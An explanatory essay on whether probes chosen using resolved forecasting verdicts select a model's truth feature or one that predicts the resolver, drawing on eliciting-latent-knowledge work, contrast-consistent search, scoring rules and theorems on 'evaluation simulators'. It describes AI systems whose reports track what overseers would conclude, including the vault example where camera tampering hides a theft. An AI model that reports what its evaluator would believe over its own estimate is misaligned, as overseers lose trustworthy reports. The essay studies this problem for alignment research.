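# Do human-judged outcomes select truth features or resolver-predicting features in AI models?

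## Forecasting verdicts and the internal features they might select

A forecasting question is a question about a future or undisclosed fact, published with rules for settling it. Platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket host many of them. People and AI systems assign probabilities to the possible answers, and after the deadline somebody records each question as Yes or No.

Those records interest researchers who study the internal workings of language models. Some methods find several directions in a model's internal activity that each behave like "this statement is true", and a few trusted labels could then identify which one represents the model's own estimate of the facts. Resolved forecasting questions look like good labels, since nobody knew the answers when the model made its prediction. However, each label records a decision made by a person, a committee or a vote, so choosing a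 feature by such labels might favour one that predicts the decision over one that tracks the event itself. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, and the arguments on either side draw on theory and on results from related problems.

### From title to verdict

Suppose a platform publishes the question "Will Halden Freight sell its Orrin terminal by 31 May?" (the company and the terminal are invented). The headline event is what the title ordinarily means, that somebody else owns the terminal by the end of May. The resolution criteria are the written rules on what counts as Yes or No, by when, and on whose evidence. Here they might require a binding agreement, signed by midnight on 31 May, to sell the whole terminal to a buyer independent of the company and its directors, with the company's stock-exchange filings as the evidence. The world state is whether Halden in fact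 met those criteria, whatever anybody later decides. After the deadline, the resolver applies the criteria and records an answer, called the verdict. The resolver may be the platform's staff, a committee, the holders of voting tokens or an AI system.

On most questions, the headline event, the world state and the verdict match. Here are three endings of the Halden story, one in which they match and two in which they do not all match.

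| What happens | Headline event | World state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden signs with an independent buyer on 12 May and hands over the terminal on 28 May. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halden signs with an independent buyer on 30 May. The handover follows in September. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Halden signs on 12 May and hands over on 28 May, but an annex to the filing shows that its own chairman controls the buyer. News agencies report a sale, and the platform's staff miss the annex. | Yes | No | Yes |

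Forecasting platforms take care to address differences between a question's title and its resolution criteria. Polymarket warns traders in its documentation that the title describes the question while the rules define how it resolves, including the source of evidence, the end date and the treatment of edge cases. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks question writers to match the title to the resolution conditions and put tedious detail in the fine print. It also checks whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria, as part of its *Question Approval Checklist*. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question "misaligned" when its letter departs from its spirit, but treats some misalignment as harmless. For example, an election question can resolve on credible media reports because they usually agree with the count.

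A forecaster who reads the criteria can allow for a misleading title. But if a resolver overlooks an annex, the mistake goes into the record, and any labels later taken from that record will include it.

### Features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a quantity that can be computed from the activations, often by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the sum measures how far a text lies along it. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a feature in this way. To train a probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on statements whose truth values are known, stores the activations, and, without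 changing the model, fits the probe's weights so that true statements score high and false ones low.

Probes of this kind do well on simple statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that Bürger and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. It used the activations at layer 12 and, after some preprocessing, separated unambiguous truths from unambiguous lies with 94% accuracy. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarizes two related results: Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that models represent truth as an approximately linear direction, and Li and colleagues (2023) made models more truthful by intervening along it.

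Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer, emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and change geometry when the model is given a simple instruction to judge correctness. Someone looking for a model's truth direction is therefore likely to find several.

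High accuracy on simple statements also doesn't show which quantity a probe reads. For "Paris is in France", the fact, the common opinion and a fact-checker's ruling all coincide, so a probe for any of them would score the same. But a model can represent these separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, on stories about a character with a false belief. Linear probes could read both what the character believed and what was true in the story. The representation of the character's belief was less robust, and changed with wording that should not have mattered. Short stories and small models are weak evidence about how a frontier model might represent a resolution committee, but they make it plausible that a model can represent someone else's view alongside the facts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't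 Say* (2026) also reports that probes recovered a well-calibrated confidence from a forecasting model whose stated probabilities were overconfident.

On a forecasting question, three candidate features matter:

- A truth feature tracks the model's own estimate of the world state.
- A resolver feature tracks the model's prediction of the verdict.
- A current-belief feature tracks what people would say now, before the outcome is known.

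### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard formulation of the difficulty of telling such candidates apart, using the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's sensors and actuators. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Humans rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they rate highly. Some of those actions stop a thief, but others let the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. A predictor that gets the footage right in such a case must somewhere represent the tampering, because the tampering produces the picture. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is how to get that information out of the predictor.

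An obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. Humans supply the training answers, but only for scenes simple enough that they can be sure what happened. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly about harder scenes.

Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that this training could produce. As a test case, they suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by probabilistic dependencies. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. If the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". From that state, the human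 simulator uses only the actions and the footage. It works out what a human would conclude from them and reports that conclusion.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every scene that the humans label correctly, so their training loss is identical and the data favours neither. Their answers differ when a plan becomes too intricate for a human to follow. The footage shows a diamond, but the predictor's state includes the theft. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers No and the human simulator answers Yes.

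Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues leave this mostly to an appendix, because they saw several promising ways to reduce or tolerate bad data and thought training could produce the human simulator even with perfect data. Anyone who trains on forecasting verdicts has to take these mistakes into account.

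### Contrast-consistent search and the remaining bits

One response to unreliable human answers is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which looks for a truth-like direction by its logical behaviour alone. It turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the model on both versions and stores the activations. From each Yes version the method subtracts the average of all the Yes versions, and it treats the No versions likewise, so that the mere presence of the word "Yes" or "No" should drop out. It then fits a probe that assigns each version a probability of being true, p(Yes) and p(No), and makes the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

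- consistency penalty = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]²
- confidence penalty = min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could meet this condition by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence penalty is there to penalize uncertain answers. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5.

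Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the total unchanged, so the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to settle it in principle without labels. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the team put a run of wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

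Collin Burns, the paper's first author, also sketched in 2022 how such a method might work on a future model that knows more than any human. One motivating case was a model trained to predict news articles from their publication dates, which ends up predicting future news very well. Burns's scheme rests on four hypotheses. The first is that such a model will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. The second is that researchers can list them all with something like CCS, perhaps by finding one and then searching for another that satisfies the same constraints without correlating with it. The third is that one of these features represents whether the statement is actually true, as far as the model can tell. The fourth is that researchers can identify that feature without supervision.

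Picking one candidate out of two takes one bit of information, and picking one out of eight takes three. Burns usually imagined that one to three bits would remain to be specified at this stage, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not change the problem much.

Burns proposed a test for the simplest case, in which the list holds only "what a human would say" and what the model itself believes. The test uses questions so hard that only the model can answer them. Because a human would not know the answers, the "what a human would say" feature should be near 50/50, while the model's own belief should be a confident True or False.

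*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) soon weakened the hope for a short list by proving that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the best possible CCS loss. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs h on the Yes version and 1 − h on the No version has zero CCS loss. The proof does not show that training will find such probes, but in the paper's experiments it did. One experiment gave a model film reviews, described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added at random that Alice thought the review positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues expected more refined methods to have the same problem with a model's simulation of what some other entity knows. A resolver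 is such an entity, and everyone has agreed to treat the resolver's opinion as the answer.

### What later outcomes rule out

If consistency does not single out the truth feature, labels have to do so, and later outcomes look like a natural source of labels. Christiano and colleagues observe that labels would favour the direct translator if they recorded what really happened in scenes that a human observer would misread. Forecasting seems to provide such labels easily. Nobody can label the Halden question on 1 May, but by early June there is an answer. A feature that tracks what people thought on 1 May should predict the answer no better than they did. Each question yields only one outcome, which depends partly on chance, so many questions are needed, but choosing among a few existing candidate features should take far fewer than training a probe from scratch.

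Burns's test needs a small adjustment for published forecasting questions, because people seldom think the odds are 50/50. They have read the news, and a market may put the probability of the Halden sale at 35%. The current-belief feature should then also give about 35%. A feature that is repeatedly confident and right on questions where the market odds were uncertain is tracking something other than current belief.

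The problem is that it might be reading something else. Suppose that on 1 May the market stands at 35%, and the model infers from old filings and the pattern of past deals that Halden will sell to an independent buyer within weeks. The truth and resolver features might both read 95%, and the current-belief feature 35%. The verdict is then Yes, which counts against the current-belief feature but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

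In a variant of this case, the model infers that the buyer will be the chairman's own firm, and also that the platform's staff rely on agency reports and rarely open an annex. The truth feature drops to 5%, since a sale to the chairman fails the criteria. The resolver feature drops only to 90%, and the market stays at 35% because traders suspect nothing. The verdict is again Yes, but it now favours the resolver feature over the truth feature by a wide margin, and the current-belief feature also looks better than the truth feature.

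Burns's test does not rule out the resolver feature here. A human asked on 1 May does not know whether Halden will sell, so a feature that predicts this human's answer cannot move far from 50/50. The resolver, however, answers in June, with access to the filings and news reports. A model that can predict what those reports will contain, and how the staff will read them, can predict with confidence on 1 May what the staff will record. The resolver feature therefore moves away from 50/50, and away from the market price, on much the same questions as the truth feature.

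If the resolver will also never learn the answer to a question, the resolver feature should fall back towards 50/50, as the test requires. But a question that nobody can ever settle produces no trustworthy label. And if the criteria default to No when there is no evidence, the resolver feature can confidently predict No, so even this signal disappears.

The closest published argument to this one is in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which discusses a proposal to hide a second set of sensors from the predictor and show their readings to the humans who write the labels, so that they catch tampering they would otherwise miss. The paper's objection is that training may produce a better human simulator, one that predicts the readings of all the sensors and outputs what a human would infer from them. Later outcomes play the same role as the hidden sensors.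 They make a badly informed judge well informed, but a feature that predicts the well-informed judge fits the new labels as well as the truth feature does.

Better judges do not remove the difficulty either. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who planned a deception label the scene, since that person knows what happened. They conclude that a reporter that simulates a more thorough human would fit those labels too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* extend the point to a series of increasingly careful judges. A model trained on the first N judges may generalise to a still more careful judge, who can still miss some kinds of tampering, rather than to the direct translator.

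None of these texts deals with forecasting platforms, so applying their argument there is an inference. They also consider worst cases. The Alignment Research Center claims only that such failures are possible, and its examples involve machines that outwit every human observer. On a forecasting platform, the stakes of a single label are lower and the errors are more ordinary. A resolver might miss an annex, or follow a question's title where it differs from the criteria. A well-read model may foresee such errors. A predictable departure is a case where the verdict differs from the world state and the model could have foreseen the difference. If the data include such cases, the labels favour the resolver feature over the truth feature. If they don't, the verdicts give no reason to prefer the truth feature.

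## Theory: what scoring against verdicts rewards

Suppose a researcher has several candidate features, reads each one as a probability of Yes, and keeps the one that best matches a set of recorded verdicts. When the verdicts depart from the truth in predictable ways, those departures favour the resolver feature. How much they favour it depends on the scoring method and on how common the departures are compared with other disagreements between the features. The mathematics is mostly standard, but applying it to features inside a language model is an inference.

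### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast based on the outcome. The Brier score, a common choice for yes-no questions, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. A forecast of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04 if the answer is Yes and 0.64 if it is No.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to state the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer costs them more. The Brier score is strictly proper. If Yes has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

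q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, and the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast falls on the right side of 50%, is a coarser measure. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) explains that it is proper but not strictly proper. If the answer is Yes, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish a truth feature from a resolver feature on any question where both give forecasts on the same side of 50%.

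### Decomposing the score

Let W be the world state and R the verdict, each equal to 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Let x be all the information the model has when it makes its prediction. Two probabilities then matter:

- f_W = P(W = 1 given x), the probability that the criteria will in fact be met
- f_R = P(R = 1 given x), the probability that the resolver will record Yes

A perfect truth feature equals f_W on every question, and a perfect resolver feature equals f_R. Now take any candidate feature g and score it against the verdicts. On each question the formula above applies, with g as the forecast and f_R as the probability of Yes. Averaging over questions gives

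E[(g − R)²] = E[(g − f_R)²] + E[f_R(1 − f_R)]

The first term on the right measures how far the candidate is from the probability of the verdict. The second is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains given x, and it is the same for every candidate. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) calls them the epistemic loss and the irreducible loss. The second loss is irreducible only relative to what the forecaster can observe (*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, 2026), so a better-informed model would have a smaller second term.

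The world state W does not appear in the formula. The first term is zero for a perfect resolver feature and E[(f_W − f_R)²], which can't be negative, for a perfect truth feature. A perfect truth feature can therefore never beat a perfect resolver feature in expectation, though it ties if f_W and f_R are equal on every question. The same is true under any other strictly proper rule. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general theorem that the expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the distribution of the recorded outcome given x.

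The version of the Halden Freight question in which the chairman secretly controls the buyer shows the size of the effect in a single case. If the truth feature matches f_W exactly and the resolver feature matches f_R exactly on this question, the expected Brier scores are as follows (lower is better).

| Feature | Reading | Scored against the verdict | Scored against the world state |
|---|---|---|---|
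| Truth | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Current belief | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Resolver | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

Features in actual models are imperfect, so the truth feature can beat the resolver feature in expectation, but only if the resolver feature is the worse estimate of f_R. This could easily happen, because a model may have been trained on a lot of text about freight companies and very little about how a platform's staff work. The resolver feature also presumably starts from the model's estimate of the event, so it would contain the errors in that estimate plus some of its own.

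The choice of scoring rule can determine which of two imperfect features scores better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules may rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Suppose that on 997 of 1,000 questions the verdict has a 50% chance of being Yes. The truth feature correctly gives 50% on these, while the resolver feature gives 44% or 56%. The other three questions are predictable departures, on which the verdict has a 95% chance of being Yes. The resolver feature gives 95% on these, and the truth feature gives 5%. The table shows each feature's average excess over the best possible score.

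| Feature | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.0024 | 0.0080 |
| Resolver | 0.0036 | 0.0072 |

The truth feature does better under the Brier score and the resolver feature does better under the logarithmic score, because the logarithmic score penalises confident misses more heavily. Under either score, any advantage the truth feature has comes from the model predicting the resolver poorly, so it would shrink in a model that predicted resolvers better.

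### The same problem in weather forecasting

Meteorologists face a similar problem because they check forecasts against instrument readings and reports that contain errors. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, found that proper scoring rules then "favour good forecasts of observations rather than of truth", so a worse forecaster of the actual weather can score better. Scores can also hide a real change in forecasting skill if the quality of the observations changes over the same period. Ferro's examples include forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing.

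Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, state that no forecast can score better on average than the distribution of the observations themselves. For forecasting questions, the observations are the verdicts, and f_R is their distribution given the information available to the model.

A later paper by the same two researchers, *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021), gives a simple example. The true quantity has mean 0 and variance 2, but the instrument's readings have variance 3, so a perfect forecast looks too narrow against them. The paper compares the perfect forecast with one that is centred half a unit too high and has variance 4. With these numbers, the perfect forecast's logarithmic score is better by 0.13 against the true values, but by only 0.003 against the readings. A forecast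 with mean 0 and variance 3 would beat both against the readings, although its variance matches the readings rather than the true values.

Some weather data come in more than one version, and Ramon (2023) measured the error that comes from arbitrarily picking one as the reference for checking seasonal forecasts. Two platforms that resolve questions about the same event under different rules would raise a similar issue.

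The parallel is limited because a model may be able to predict some of a resolver's errors, such as those caused by a tendency to overlook annexes. Bessac and Naveau mostly model errors as noise of a known form, which the forecaster cannot predict.

### Random and predictable errors

Let a be the probability that the resolver records No although the criteria were met, and b the probability that the resolver records Yes although they were not. Both may depend on x. The probability of a Yes verdict is then

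f_R = (1 − a)f_W + b(1 − f_W)

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, use this relation to work out when wrong labels do harm. In the simplest case the resolver flips verdicts at random with a constant rate h, so that a = b = h and

f_R = h + (1 − 2h)f_W

When h is below one half, this is an upward-sloping line, so the questions keep their order from least to most likely. With h = 0.1, an f_W of 0.95 becomes an f_R of 0.86, 0.5 stays at 0.5, and 0.05 becomes 0.14. A researcher who rescales a perfect truth feature to fit the verdicts will recover f_R exactly, so the feature will tie with a perfect resolver feature. Even without rescaling, the truth feature loses at most h² per question on the Brier score, or 0.01 in this example.

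The order also stays the same if the resolver makes one kind of error more often than the other, provided that both error rates are constant and add up to less than one. Accuracy may still fall. If a resolver wrongly records No in 20% of the cases that deserve a Yes, and never errs the other way, a question with an f_W of 0.6 has an f_R of 0.48, so No is the better guess about the verdict even though Yes is more likely to be correct.

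If the resolver's error rate varies between questions, f_R can rank them in a different order from f_W. Suppose one question has an f_W of 0.9 but unclear criteria, so the resolver errs 30% of the time, while another has an f_W of 0.8 and an error rate of 1%. Their f_R values are 0.66 and 0.79, so the resolver is more likely to say Yes to the second question, even though its true answer is less likely to be Yes. Menon and colleagues prove that f_W and f_R still always lie on the same side of 50% if the error rate is below one half on every question and does not depend on the true answer. Under those conditions, the best yes-no guess about the verdict is also the best guess about the true answer.

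They also identify a fairly broad class of errors that preserves the whole order. Errors in this class are most common on questions where f_W is near 50%, become rarer as f_W moves towards 0% or 100%, and meet a further technical condition. They consider this a reasonable model of human labellers, who make more mistakes on harder items. In one test, they flipped training labels for handwritten sixes and sevens, more often for digits that were hard to tell apart. With 16% of the labels wrong, two learning methods still classified about 99% of the test digits correctly. With 30% wrong, the two methods classified 94% and 96% correctly.

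Forecasting questions fit this model less well. An election may be close to 50/50 a month ahead and easy to resolve the morning after, so an f_W near 50% doesn't necessarily mean the question will be hard to resolve. The resolver may also get a question wrong when the model is nearly certain of the answer. In the Halden example, f_W is 0.05 and f_R is 0.90. If the staff never miss a genuine sale, they must record a false Yes in about 89% of the cases where the criteria were not met. That error rate is well above one half, and it depends on the true answer as well as on the question. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) argues that label errors in real data probably depend on both.

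Rescaling can't repair this, because it gives all questions with the same reading the same new value. Imagine 100 questions on which the truth feature reads 0.05. On 99 of them f_R is also 0.05, but on the Halden question it is 0.90. The best single replacement for 0.05 is the average f_R, 0.0585, which is almost right for the 99 but far too low for Halden. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* gives the resulting loss as the variance of f_R among questions with the same reading, here about 0.007 per question. A resolver feature that distinguishes Halden from the others avoids this loss.

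Whether an error is random or predictable depends on x. The missed annex is random for a model with no information about the staff's habits, but it may be predictable for one given hundreds of the platform's past resolutions. A feature fitted to verdicts can learn such predictable mistakes along with the facts.

### Corrected scores

Several methods try to recover the score that a forecast would have earned against the truth. Ferro's "error-corrected" rules adjust the score so that, averaged over the possible observation errors, it equals the ordinary score against the true value. Let S(g, R) be the Brier score of g against the verdict and S(g, 1 − R) its score against the opposite answer. For a resolver with a constant error rate h, a corrected score with this property is

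((1 − h) × S(g, R) − h × S(g, 1 − R)) / (1 − 2h)

Suppose the resolver is wrong 10% of the time (h = 0.1) and the reading is 0.8 on a question that deserves a Yes. The corrected score is −0.035 if the resolver records Yes, which happens 90% of the time, and 0.715 if it records No. The average is 0.04, the same score the reading would have received against the truth.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) develops corrections of this type for paying forecasters when nobody has clean outcomes, and stresses that they depend on knowing the error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020), on forecasting whether published research will replicate, describes finding an outcome measure with known error rates as the remaining challenge. Its own method estimates the rates, under some assumptions, from all participants' predictions across many questions. That may work poorly on a market that pays out according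 to the verdict, because traders who foresee a wrong verdict will bet on it. Their agreement with the resolver therefore isn't evidence that the resolver was right.

Another approach changes the forecast instead of the score. Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024) prove in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* that a proper rule stays proper for the truth if each forecast of the true value is first converted into a forecast of the noisy observation. For a constant error rate h, this means replacing a reading g with h + (1 − 2h)g. They warn that the resulting scores may rank forecasts wrongly if some forecasts are scored against noisier observations than others, so a researcher should score all candidate features on the same questions.

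Bessac and Naveau instead average the ordinary score over the possible true values, given the observation. A researcher could apply this to verdicts by asking an auditor how likely each one is to be right. If the auditor gave a Yes verdict an 80% chance of being right, the feature's score would be 80% of its score against Yes plus 20% of its score against No.

Correcting scores with a constant error rate does not help against predictable departures. If the resolver errs on three questions in 1,000, h is 0.003. On a departure where the resolver feature reads 0.95 and the truth feature reads 0.05, a Yes verdict puts the resolver feature ahead by 0.900 on the ordinary Brier score. The correction raises its lead slightly, to 0.905. An effective correction would need the error rate for that particular kind of question. Somebody would have to check such verdicts against the underlying evidence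 to learn that rate, and the researcher could then use the checked answers as labels.

### Three departures in a thousand questions

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 resolved questions, three of which are predictable departures. On each of those three, the resolver feature assigns a probability of 0.95 to the verdict the resolver recorded, and the truth feature assigns it 0.05. The two features agree exactly on the other 997.

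One way to compare the two features is by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability the resolver feature gave to the whole set of verdicts divided by the probability the truth feature gave. The 997 shared readings cancel out. Each of the three departures contributes a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the total is 19³ = 6,859 to 1 in favour of the resolver feature. A researcher who started with odds of 100 to 1 that the truth feature was the better predictor of verdicts would finish at about 69 to 1 against it.

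This assumes that all three verdicts went as the resolver feature predicted, which happens about 86% of the time if its 95% is accurate. If one verdict goes the other way, the ratio falls to 19 to 1.

The difference in accuracy is tiny by comparison. The resolver feature gets three more questions right out of 1,000, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy, rounded to the nearest percentage point, would probably call it a tie.

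Real features will also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the resolver. Suppose they fall on opposite sides of 50% on another 50 questions, and each is equally likely to be right. Each question changes the difference in their correct answers by one, in either direction. Over 50 questions, that difference has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7, which is much larger than the effect of the three departures. The truth feature would get more correct answers about 34% of the time.

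More questions would eventually reveal the difference, because the resolver feature's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the lead's standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. If departures stay at 0.3% and random disagreements at 5%, the expected lead reaches two standard deviations at about 22,000 questions, and few researchers would have a clean set that large.

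Likelihoods may need far fewer departures, depending on how confident the features are when they disagree at random. If they typically read 0.55 and 0.45, each random disagreement moves the natural log of the likelihood ratio by only 0.2. Fifty of them have a combined standard deviation of 1.4, while the three departures contribute 8.8, so the resolver feature almost always scores higher. If the random disagreements are as sharp as the departures, at 0.95 against 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 21, and the departures are too small to stand out from the noise. But features that contradict each other at 95% and are each right half the time are badly overconfident on those questions. If the researcher can recognise such questions and move the readings towards 50%, most of that noise will disappear.

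### How many questions it takes to meet a departure

Let d be the share of questions that are predictable departures. If the questions are independent, the chance that a sample of n contains no departures is (1 − d)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−dn) when d is small. This chance falls to 5% when dn is about 3, so a sample of about 3/d questions has a 95% chance of containing at least one departure. That is about 300 questions if departures make up 1% of questions, 1,000 at 0.3%, and 3,000 at 0.1%.

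Someone who follows Burns's plan might use far fewer verdicts, since a handful could be enough to choose among eight candidates. At a departure rate of 0.3%, a set of 20 verdicts has only a 6% chance of containing a departure, and a set of 100 has a 26% chance. Without a departure, the choice between truth and resolver features depends on chance and on how well each predicts ordinary verdicts. Adding verdicts reduces the role of chance and makes the set more likely to include a departure. A single clear departure counts 19 to 1 against the truth feature.

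The value of d is hard to estimate from a platform's records. The share of disputed verdicts is a poor substitute, since some disputed verdicts are correct, some wrong verdicts go unchallenged, and not every wrong verdict is foreseeable. Questions are also seldom independent. A platform may publish dozens of questions about one election, and a single odd reading of a shared rule would turn many of them into departures. In that case, d is the share of independent groups of questions that contain a departure, and 3/d is a number of groups. The number of individual questions can be much larger.

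## Theory: how a chosen feature behaves where the resolver fails

A researcher who picks a feature because it matches resolvers' verdicts will mostly want to use it on questions that no resolver could answer reliably. Suppose the researcher asks whether Halden Freight's directors knew, when they approved the sale, that their chairman controlled the buyer. No filing records what they knew, and the directors have reason to deny it. The model may still infer from the company's past deals that they probably knew, so a truth feature might read 85%. A resolver feature might read 10%, because a platform's staff would find no evidence and record No.

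The two features agree on most ordinary questions, so a researcher who has chosen the resolver feature may not notice having done so until someone relies on it for a question like this one.

### Honest agents and evaluation simulators

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about when training produces an AI that reports its own beliefs and when it produces one that reports what its evaluator would believe. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions, and diamonds for the score that training is meant to raise. An arrow means that one thing influences another, and an arrow from a fact into a square means that the decision-maker can see that fact.

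Their first example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody records it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the AI's answer. It also has no arrow from sunshine to the score, because the developers cannot reward an answer for matching something they never observe. Friedl and colleagues call such a fact latent. In the Halden case, the chairman's control of the buyer is latent for staff who do not open the annex.

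Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes pass on a wrong call, and is then honest but not truthful. They prove that the two properties coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose information settles the answer. Forecasters seldom have such information, so an honest forecast can easily turn out wrong. This definition of honesty is also coarser than a truth feature because it concerns only the agent's best guess, so the honest answer is Yes whether the agent is 51% or 99% sure of it.

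An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct. The term is a broader name for the human simulator, since the evaluator may also be a committee or another AI system. On a forecasting platform, the evaluator is the resolver.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it does as well as possible at the training objective, even when circumstances change. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the answer most likely to be true. For a yes-no question, this means f_W, the probability that the criteria will be met, and f_R, the probability of a Yes verdict, fall on opposite sides of 50%.

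The Halden question with the hidden annex is an example of a learnable mistake, with an f_W of 0.05 and an f_R of 0.90. A resolver who flips one verdict in ten at random makes no learnable mistakes, since f_R stays on the same side of 50% as f_W. A resolver who errs only towards No can make learnable mistakes when f_W is just above 50%, even though nobody can predict which verdicts will be wrong.

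In the proof, training rewards agreement with the evaluator, so on a question with a learnable mistake the evaluator's answer scores best, and a fully capable agent gives it. To show that the agent doesn't believe this answer, Friedl and colleagues rely on their result about agents whose information settles the question. Most forecasts don't meet that condition, but this step still holds if the agent's probabilities are accurate enough to rank the more likely answer first.

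Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy does not favor any one of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. Later the AI sees code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earned the same score throughout training, so the training data cannot determine which one the AI will follow now.

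This theorem establishes a possibility without estimating how likely it is. It also depends heavily on its indifference condition. A strategy is formally defined as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either, so the theorem doesn't apply to developers who have good grounds to expect the honest agent.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers use the same set of variables, that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The first theorem further requires that the agent's answer affect nothing else that influences its score. This requirement is reasonable for a feature inside a model, which no resolver sees, but less so for a published forecast that might sway a resolver.

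Forecasting questions often violate the assumption that questions are unambiguous. If Halden gives the buyer a 99-year lease, the criteria may not determine whether Halden has sold the whole terminal. A truth feature then has no definite world state to track, and the question may never have an answer other than the resolver's verdict.

### Choosing instead of training

Both theorems concern an agent shaped by feedback. A researcher selecting a feature does not change the model and can only choose from existing candidates, so the theorems apply at most by analogy. When the features are accurate and there are many questions, which feature is selected depends largely on which candidates are available.

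| Candidates on the list | Choice if the verdicts include no predictable departures | Choice if they include some |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and current belief | Truth | Truth, unless departures are common |
| Truth and resolver | Either, depending on how the researcher breaks the tie | Resolver |
| Resolver and current belief | Resolver | Resolver |

If the list has no resolver feature, the resolver's learnable mistakes do little harm. On the Halden question with the hidden annex, the truth feature's expected Brier score is 0.42 worse than the current-belief feature's. But on a question where the truth feature correctly gives 95%, the market is at 35%, and the resolver makes no mistake, the truth feature's expected score is 0.36 better. Two such questions more than make up for one mistake like that on the Halden question.

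The last row of the table is a worse case than any in the theorems. If the search missed the truth feature, or the model never computes one, the researcher will select the resolver feature even if every verdict is correct.

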